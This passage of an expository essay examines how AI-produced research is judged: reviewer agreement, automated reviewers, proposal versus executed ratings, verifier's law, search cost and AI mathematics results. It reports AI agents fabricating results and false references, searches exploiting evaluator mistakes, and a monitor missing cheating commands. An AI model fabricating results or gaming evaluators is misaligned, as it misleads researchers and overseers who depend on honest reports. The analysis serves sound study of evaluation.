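| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
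| Average score, with code and results | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's papers looked competitive when judged by the manuscripts alone. The same automated reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to papers that ICLR, another leading conference, accepted in 2025, and 5.34 to papers it rejected. When the code and results were also available, scores fell for all three agents, and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 to 0.09. The two reviews used different reviewers, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop.

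Zhang and colleagues identified three main failures. Some papers contained fabricated results, such as numbers that did not match the output files or comparisons with methods the agent had never run. Others had underpowered experiments, for example with one small dataset or a single random seed. In others, the agent did not carry out its own plan. A careful reader can often spot an underpowered experiment in the manuscript, but a fabricated number looks the same as a real one. A search guided by the manuscript-only score could therefore favor fabrication, because it takes less work than a successful experiment.

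The automated reviewer also had trouble with papers written by people. Its scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by only 0.25 points on average, while the human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. A new group of human reviewers would show a smaller gap, about 0.9 points if their scores correlated with the original ones at 0.59, as the two committees' scores did at NeurIPS in 2021, and if acceptance depended only on the original scores. That is still more than three times the automated reviewer's gap.

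Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference. They knew that agents had written the papers, which may have influenced their judgment. Newer agents have also been released since then. A more recent study, *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), compared 456 attempts by agents with the decisions behind 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks. The agents frequently missed key decisions. But the study measured how closely the agents' decisions matched the human ones, and a different decision may also be a good one.

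*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used better-informed judges. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers graded the agents' attempts and rejected both. They knew from experience what a good answer required, but this kind of evaluation needs a new unpublished paper for every question.

### Judging a proposal and judging a result

Reviewers can also judge an idea before anyone has tried it, which takes much less work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how such ratings change once the ideas are carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas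 had come from. The table compares their ratings, out of 10, with earlier ratings of the proposals alone.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four ratings. If we take the later overall rating as the true value, the proposal ratings overstated the model's ideas by 1.98 points and the human ideas by 0.63. A search that chose ideas by their proposal ratings would have favored the model's ideas, although the human ideas scored higher in the end. That final lead is less certain, because it is not statistically significant when each project counts once.

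Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. After execution, they could see whether the method worked and noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and results that might not generalize. Six of the model's proposals included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages. The researchers replaced these with automatic evaluations to save time and money. Leaving out those six proposals did not change the conclusions.

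Ratings before and after execution were weakly correlated in most cases. For the excitement of the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so choosing the proposals rated most exciting would have tended to select worse projects.

A proposal's rating is therefore a poor proxy for the finished project's rating, but finishing a project is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for 103 hours of work, before computing costs. Reviews added about $210 per project. The team suggests training models on past results to predict which ideas will work. Researchers could use such a model to choose which ideas to try, as proxies are used in Janus, and still use experiments to determine whether an idea succeeded.

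Carrying out a research idea replaces some judgment with measurement, since an experiment can show whether a method beats the alternatives. People still have to judge whether the result is new or important.

### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

Scoring work in mathematics also takes judgment, because a computer can check a proof, but the check establishes only that the statement is true. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

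The medalists accept that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those insights until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. The medalists fear that AI companies will produce solutions too quickly for this process, leaving true statements that nobody has absorbed.

In the score equation, V is understanding and S is the number of solved problems. S tracked V because people could rarely solve a hard problem without understanding something new. If an AI system can solve one without that understanding, the correlation may fail, as the fluorescent-protein model did on variants far from its training data. The bijection that pairs two lists is a small example of a correct answer without insight. But AI proofs can contain new ideas, and the medalists are partly concerned that nobody will take the time to develop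 them.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. For the second group, a solution has value in itself rather than as a proxy for understanding.

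Gowers also gives an example that supports the medalists. At about age 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, an attempt that would score zero if only solved problems counted. But while trying, he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later made other mathematics easier to learn.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two further replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and argues that they can build on verified machine proofs too. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but notes that universities have long rewarded researchers for the number of papers they publish, so mathematicians were already using output as a proxy before AI became so good at producing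 it.

Solved problems are still a strong measure of what an AI system can do, because other people chose the problems, often decades ago, and a proof checker rejects false proofs however persuasive they are. They are a weak measure of whether mathematics as a whole is advancing. The medalists do not propose a replacement score, but the process they describe suggests measuring whether other mathematicians eventually teach and use the ideas, which would take years to observe.

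### Rubrics and panels

Cortes and Lawrence suggest a rubric with separate scores for clarity, rigor, significance and originality, and a fixed rule for combining them. The fixed rule prevents reviewers from reaching different overall scores only because they weight the criteria differently. For example, if two reviewers both give a paper 8 for rigor and 4 for originality, one who weights rigor at 70% and originality at 30% arrives at 6.8, while one who reverses the weights arrives at 5.2.

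Rubrics can't remove disagreement about the separate scores. In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers also rated each paper's potential impact, and the two committees' ratings correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the overall score. The impact rating had only two levels, which may explain part of the difference. When judge models use rubrics, they focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviewers, according to research summarized in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

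Using several judges reduces the effect of personal opinion. If k reviewers judge independently, Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply that the average scores of two such panels correlate at

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/k)

The model predicts a correlation between two committees' average scores of 0.50 with one reviewer each, 0.75 with three, 0.86 with six and 0.92 with twelve, so each additional reviewer helps less. The actual committees had at least three reviewers per paper, yet their averages correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with the 0.50 predicted for single reviewers. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and came to share opinions, and the model would count that agreement as quality.

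Shared opinions also limit panels of judge models. Zhang and colleagues report that both kinds of automated review in their study credited papers for honesty about negative results, which they say human reviewers would not count as a strength. Adding more reviewers with the same tendency would make the scores steadier without correcting them. Training may not be enough to make human reviewers consistent, either. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) cites a randomized trial that found inconsistency even among trained reviewers.

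### Required evidence

Reviewers who see only the manuscript have no way to detect a fabricated number, so requiring authors to submit their code and logs helps in a way that adding reviewers can't. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals and conferences require both for automated research, after finding faults such as data leakage and selective reporting of good results in two AI research systems. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, used both AI and human reviewers. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a paper that also had to pass correctness checks and a code audit there. An agent that invents results could also invent a log, so rerunning the code provides stronger evidence than reading the files.

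Such requirements can also exclude good work. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 120 visual puzzles, each of which shows a few examples of a hidden rule and asks for the rule's effect on a new grid. A language model solved 93 puzzles when it only had to give the answers, but 68 with the best method when it had to write a program that carried out the rule.

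In return, the evaluator could run each program on the examples. Programs that failed the examples almost never gave the right answer on the new grid, so rejecting them discarded very few correct answers. The model found programs that reproduced every example for 106 puzzles, but it still failed to solve at least 38 of them. Running the code is therefore useful for filtering out bad explanations, but it does not prove that an explanation is right.

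### Later outcomes

Reviewers can't see a paper's future citations, so citations offer a separate check on their decisions. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the review scores of accepted papers and their citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, so reviewers were somewhat better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking strong ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

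Citations are also a proxy, since they measure attention within a field and miss uses outside it. Replication tests whether a result appears again when other researchers repeat the experiment. It can expose fabricated numbers and results that depended on a lucky random seed, but it may take as much work as the original experiment, and a trivial result can replicate perfectly.

Neither outcome arrives soon enough to guide a search directly. Researchers can instead use known outcomes to test the judges, by having them score old papers and checking whether the scores predict which results held up. For judge models, this works only with papers whose outcomes were not in the training data.

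## Whether problems that are easier to check are the ones search solves

Automated search has broken records in matrix multiplication, where a program can check a candidate in under a millisecond. It has done much worse at open-ended research, where experts have to judge the results. Verifier's law would explain this pattern. Under this law, the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In July 2025 Wei predicted that "in the next few years" AI would solve every solvable problem that has all five properties of easy checking.

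The law could mean three different things about easy checking:

- It is sufficient, so AI will solve every solvable problem whose answers are easy to check.
- It is necessary, so AI will solve only those problems.
- It is helpful, so AI will solve those problems sooner or at lower cost.

Wei predicts that easy checking is enough for AI to solve a problem, but does not claim that it is necessary. Anyone who uses the law to identify research that AI can't do is assuming that it is necessary.

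The prediction is hard to refute because an unsolved problem may have no solution. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has since solved them. But Wei notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would have struggled to become popular. AI therefore had few hard-to-check benchmarks to fail on.

### The expected cost of a search

Suppose a language model writes candidates independently, and each is right with probability p. The first success comes on attempt k with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, which makes the average number of attempts 1/p. Each attempt has to be written and checked, so

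expected cost = (generation cost + checking cost) / p

Easy checking reduces only one of these three quantities. A 128-bit encryption key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and a computer can check a guess almost instantly by trying to decrypt a message with it. But a random guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a billion computers each checked a billion random guesses per second, they would take about 11 trillion years on average to find the key, or half that if they never repeated a guess.

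Faster checking also helps little when generating a candidate costs much more than checking it. If writing a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs 1 cent, making the check free would save only about 1%. But if checking means paying a researcher $2,660 to carry out the idea, as in Si and colleagues' study, nearly all the money goes on checking.

A graded score can make the encryption key easy to find. Suppose the computer displayed how many of a guess's 128 bits were right. Anyone could start from a random guess, flip one bit at a time and keep the flips that raise the count. This would find the key in at most 129 checks, even though each check is no faster than before.

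Suppose a solution has m steps and each attempt at a step is right with probability q. If the check only passes or fails the whole solution, every step must be right in the same attempt, which takes 1/qᵐ attempts on average. If the score shows whether each step is right, the search needs only about m/q attempts at single steps. For ten steps and q = 1/10, that is about a hundred attempts at single steps instead of ten billion at the whole solution.

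A better proposer can have the same effect. If a model gets each of the ten steps right 90% of the time, about 35% of its complete attempts succeed, so it needs about three attempts on average, even without partial credit.

The cost formula assumes that the check never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts a fraction f of the wrong candidates, the share of accepted candidates that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

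| Candidates that are right (p) | Wrong candidates accepted (f) | Accepted candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | one in 10,000 | 1% |
| one in a million | one in a billion | 99.9% |
| 6% | 1% | 86% |

A weak proposer therefore needs an almost perfect check, while a strong one can work with a check that makes some mistakes. If a search learns to exploit those mistakes, f rises as the search runs.

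### One checker and 68 open conjectures

A benchmark from Epoch AI shows how much p can vary when the checker stays the same. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and the same program checks every submission.

Five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. The table covers both sets of attempts.

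| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs that are almost bipartite | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Primes that divide sums of pairs | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Trees inside graphs with many edges | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
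| How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | unresolved | 0 of 172 | none |

One conjecture was solved in all six attempts, while 56 others went unsolved in 172 attempts, and the checker doesn't explain why. Part of the difference may come from writing proofs in Lean, whose library lacks some results that mathematicians rely on. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money while formalizing it.

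Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a resolution costs about $10,000, since an attempt costs $300 and 3% of attempts succeed. That figure is an average over the whole set. The colouring conjecture cost about $159 per success, while the conjectures with no successes could cost far more than $10,000 each, or that model might be unable to resolve them. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 for each of the five resolutions.

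These results count against the idea that easy checking is enough, but they don't quite refute Wei. Lean gives no partial credit, so the problems lack Wei's fifth property, continuous reward, and the "few years" are not over. The 67-problem study is a closer test because many of its problems had graded scores. AlphaEvolve still fell short of the best known result on some of them.

### The checking gap in complexity theory

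The *checking gap* is the difference between the cost of finding a solution and the cost of checking one. Complexity theorists study it with problems such as 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables or their opposites, and at least one of the three must hold. For example:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or w) and (x or not z or not w)

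Setting x to true and the other variables to false satisfies all three conditions. A program can check this by reading the conditions once. Finding such values by trying every combination can take 2ⁿ checks for n variables, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables.

3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can answer in polynomial time without being given a proposed solution. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

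Many complexity theorists had assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, meaning at least 2^(δn) steps for some constant δ > 0. In October 2026, AI systems found faster algorithms, and Anthropic published one of them as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

The notation 2^o(n) stands for subexponential time, in which the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, as in 2^√n. For n = 10,000, 2^√n is 2¹⁰⁰, far less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but it eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. A subexponential algorithm like this therefore narrows the gap between the time needed to find a solution and the time needed to check one, but it doesn't close that gap, and P versus NP remains open.

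Complexity theory doesn't determine how hard a particular research problem will be. Its worst-case results describe the hardest inputs of each size, but ordinary software easily solves many large 3-SAT formulas from engineering. A single research problem doesn't have a worst case. A very short program can solve it by printing the correct answer, and the theory doesn't measure how hard that program is to find.

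Knowing whether P equals NP would not tell us how hard it is to find a proof of a particular conjecture. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is a problem in NP, because a program can check a proposed proof line by line. If P differs from NP, no algorithm finds such proofs in polynomial time for every statement, but a particular conjecture may have a proof that is easy to find. If P equals NP, the best algorithm might still be too slow to use.

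### Wentworth and Christiano on checking

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people have taken the wrong intuition about checking from P and NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the usual belief that checking is easier than finding amounts to saying that this holds when checking is easy. Wentworth's example of a problem where finding is easier than checking is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

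Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the intuition comes mostly from everyday work. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and people can tell that software is useful without being able to build it. The halting problem is hard only if the checker has to judge every program it is given. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously stop and ask for another.

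Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product would probably have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two large prime factors. If the primes are supplied with the product, the check is quick. Google applied this principle to quantum circuits by requiring a proof with every candidate.

Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when someone is trying to fool the checker, or when a claim covers every possible case. For example, writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's software has no weakness. Christiano responded that a second person or AI can look for weaknesses, and that confirming one is usually easy once someone points it out. In a contest for harmful code that looks innocent, he found that even laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly when shown them.

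Wentworth objected that people would fail to notice the cases where this doesn't work, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano suggested looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and using software, where an attacker can settle the argument by breaking in.

Wentworth's point about an adversary matters for automated search even when no one intends to deceive, because selecting for high scores also selects candidates that the evaluator overrates. Christiano's remedy depends on finding the flaw first, and even the best monitor in HackBench missed more than a quarter of the cheating commands.

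Wei accepts that checking a solution is sometimes harder than proposing one. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but testing whether the diet is healthy would take years. Wei says people can often make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. FrontierMath Erdős needed such preparation. Other people had already written 50 of the 68 statements in Lean, and Bloom reviewed AI-written versions of the other 18.

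### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI's release of math results on 6 October 2026 tests whether a problem must be easy to check for search to solve it. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and organized its results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

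The 372 groups correspond to 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of all the problems tried, the model fully solved about 234, or 6%, and made at least some progress on 9%.

The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. Each full solution took about 17 attempts, so if failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, the expected-cost formula gives $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. A few results used much more computing than average, and the failures may have too.

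Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement with a general argument. A short program can't check such an argument the way it can check a set of points. Adamczewski and Bloom note that most open problems are of this kind. AI can therefore solve problems that lack the quick checks AlphaEvolve relies on.

Someone who counts any formal proof as easy to check could still argue that search solves only problems whose solutions are easy to check, since Lean can check a general argument once someone has written it in Lean's language. For one of OpenAI's results, about the Riemann zeta function, the paper is 199 pages long but the formal statement is nine lines. A mathematician who trusts Lean has to read only those nine lines and the definitions they use.

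But according to Leech and colleagues, only 42% of the results in the release came with a complete Lean proof at first, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated the argument of one, and the other two used its construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, fourteen other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. These counts include only errors people had found in four days.

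### Search, training or acceptance

Checking could have contributed to these results in three ways. The model could have tested its attempts in Lean while it worked, OpenAI could have trained it on other problems with checkable answers, or people could have used Lean only to decide which finished results to believe.

The evidence for Lean's role is clearest at the last stage. OpenAI said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them, so a result did not have to pass Lean before release. The order was similar in August, when OpenAI released solutions to ten other problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model found the arguments, people and the model turned them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs.

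The search may still have had checks, since a model can reread its own argument, test small cases and abandon an approach that fails. These checks are fallible, but by the calculation above, that is often good enough when the proposer is strong.

Automatic checking is most likely to have made a large difference in training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A program can check many answers in both fields. OpenAI's October announcement does not describe the model's training, so the link to these results is an inference.

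If the inference is right, AI needs easy checks on practice problems but not on the problem it finally solves. An earlier result fits this explanation. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built to search through proof strategies.

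The First Proof project tested AI on research problems that its contributors had solved but not published, and people had to grade the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes correctness on these problems as hard to establish without expert review. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and that seven of the ten problems had at least one submission with a passing grade. AI therefore found acceptable answers to most of the problems, even though checking them took a lot of time and expert effort.

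All these examples come from mathematics, where experts eventually agree on whether a proof is correct. They show that AI can do without a fast automatic check on the final problem, but they provide no evidence about problems where experts would keep disagreeing, such as which research direction is most promising.

### Selection bias in success stories

People often choose problems for AI because they can score the answers, and this alone can make easy checking look necessary for success. Suppose a program can check the answers to 1,000 of 10,000 open problems, and AI solves 5% of the problems it tries, checkable or not. If developers try all 1,000 checkable problems and 200 of the others, AI will solve 50 checkable problems and 10 others. Five in six successes would be on checkable problems, even though checkability had no effect on the success rate.

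Successes on hard-to-score problems are also harder to recognize. An AI system might write an unusually good explanation of a theorem, but no program would count it as a solved problem.

Failures often go unreported as well. Tao called this reporting bias in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that, in its August release, OpenAI gave the cost of the ten solutions but not the number of problems on which it had spent money without success. If each attempt costs $2,000, ten solutions cost $2,000 each if they took ten attempts and $200,000 each if they took a thousand.

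Several projects have reported how many problems they tried.

| Set | Problems or statements | How people checked answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | written proofs, with Lean for fewer than half | about 234 fully (6%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, $300 budget, best model | 68 | Lean | 2 (3%) |
| Earlier search of formalized Erdős statements | 353 | Lean | 9 (3%) |
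| First Proof, second round | 10 | expert referees | 7 with a passing grade (70%) |

The set that was slowest to check had the highest success rate. This does not show that slow checking helps, because the First Proof problems were already known to have short proofs, while Bloom chose the 68 Erdős conjectures for being difficult and interesting. The models and budgets also differed. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would have to compare problems of similar difficulty.

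The nine successes in the earlier Erdős search cover only seven problems, and the search unambiguously resolved four of them. One problem asked about the "density" of a set without specifying which kind, and the AI disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems comes close to testing whether easy checking is enough for search to solve a problem. It contains 50 unsolved problems, each with a program that checks proposed answers. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows and columns, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in a moment, but mathematicians had looked for such a matrix for about two decades. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a report that credited three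 people and Claude.

Until then, easy checking had not been enough to solve the problem. There were 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ possible grids, too many to search blindly, so the solvers needed a much better way to propose candidates.

The collection has changed over time. Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs could miss correct solutions, and another because it doubted that a small enough counterexample existed. It also removed a problem about hypergraphs, which it judged not notable enough. That problem had been the subject of Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10% to 40% of the collection's problems have no solution of the required form.

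The number of attempts is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a standard test in which each model tries each problem four times, with up to one million output tokens per attempt. But anyone can work on the problems independently of that test, as the people behind the Hadamard matrix did. In June, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website.

### Tasks that are hard to score

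The research organization METR has compared AI with people on both easy-to-score and hard-to-score tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. These results fit the view that easy checking helps, but poor performance on two kinds of task is weak evidence that it is necessary.

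The comparison is limited because designing a useful evaluation may be harder than the coding tasks for reasons unrelated to scoring. InnovationEval also suggests that factors other than scoring matter, since its agents could measure their progress and still invented little of value.

Data from companies' own work also suggest that checkable tasks give too favourable a picture. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines how long a task OpenAI's and Google's models can complete at an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios don't measure the effect of scoring alone, because real work also differs from METR's tasks in many other ways, such as unclear instructions.

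Changing only the evaluator is a more direct test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an algorithm. Some of AI's apparent advantage on easy-to-check tasks therefore comes from checks that cover only part of what people want.
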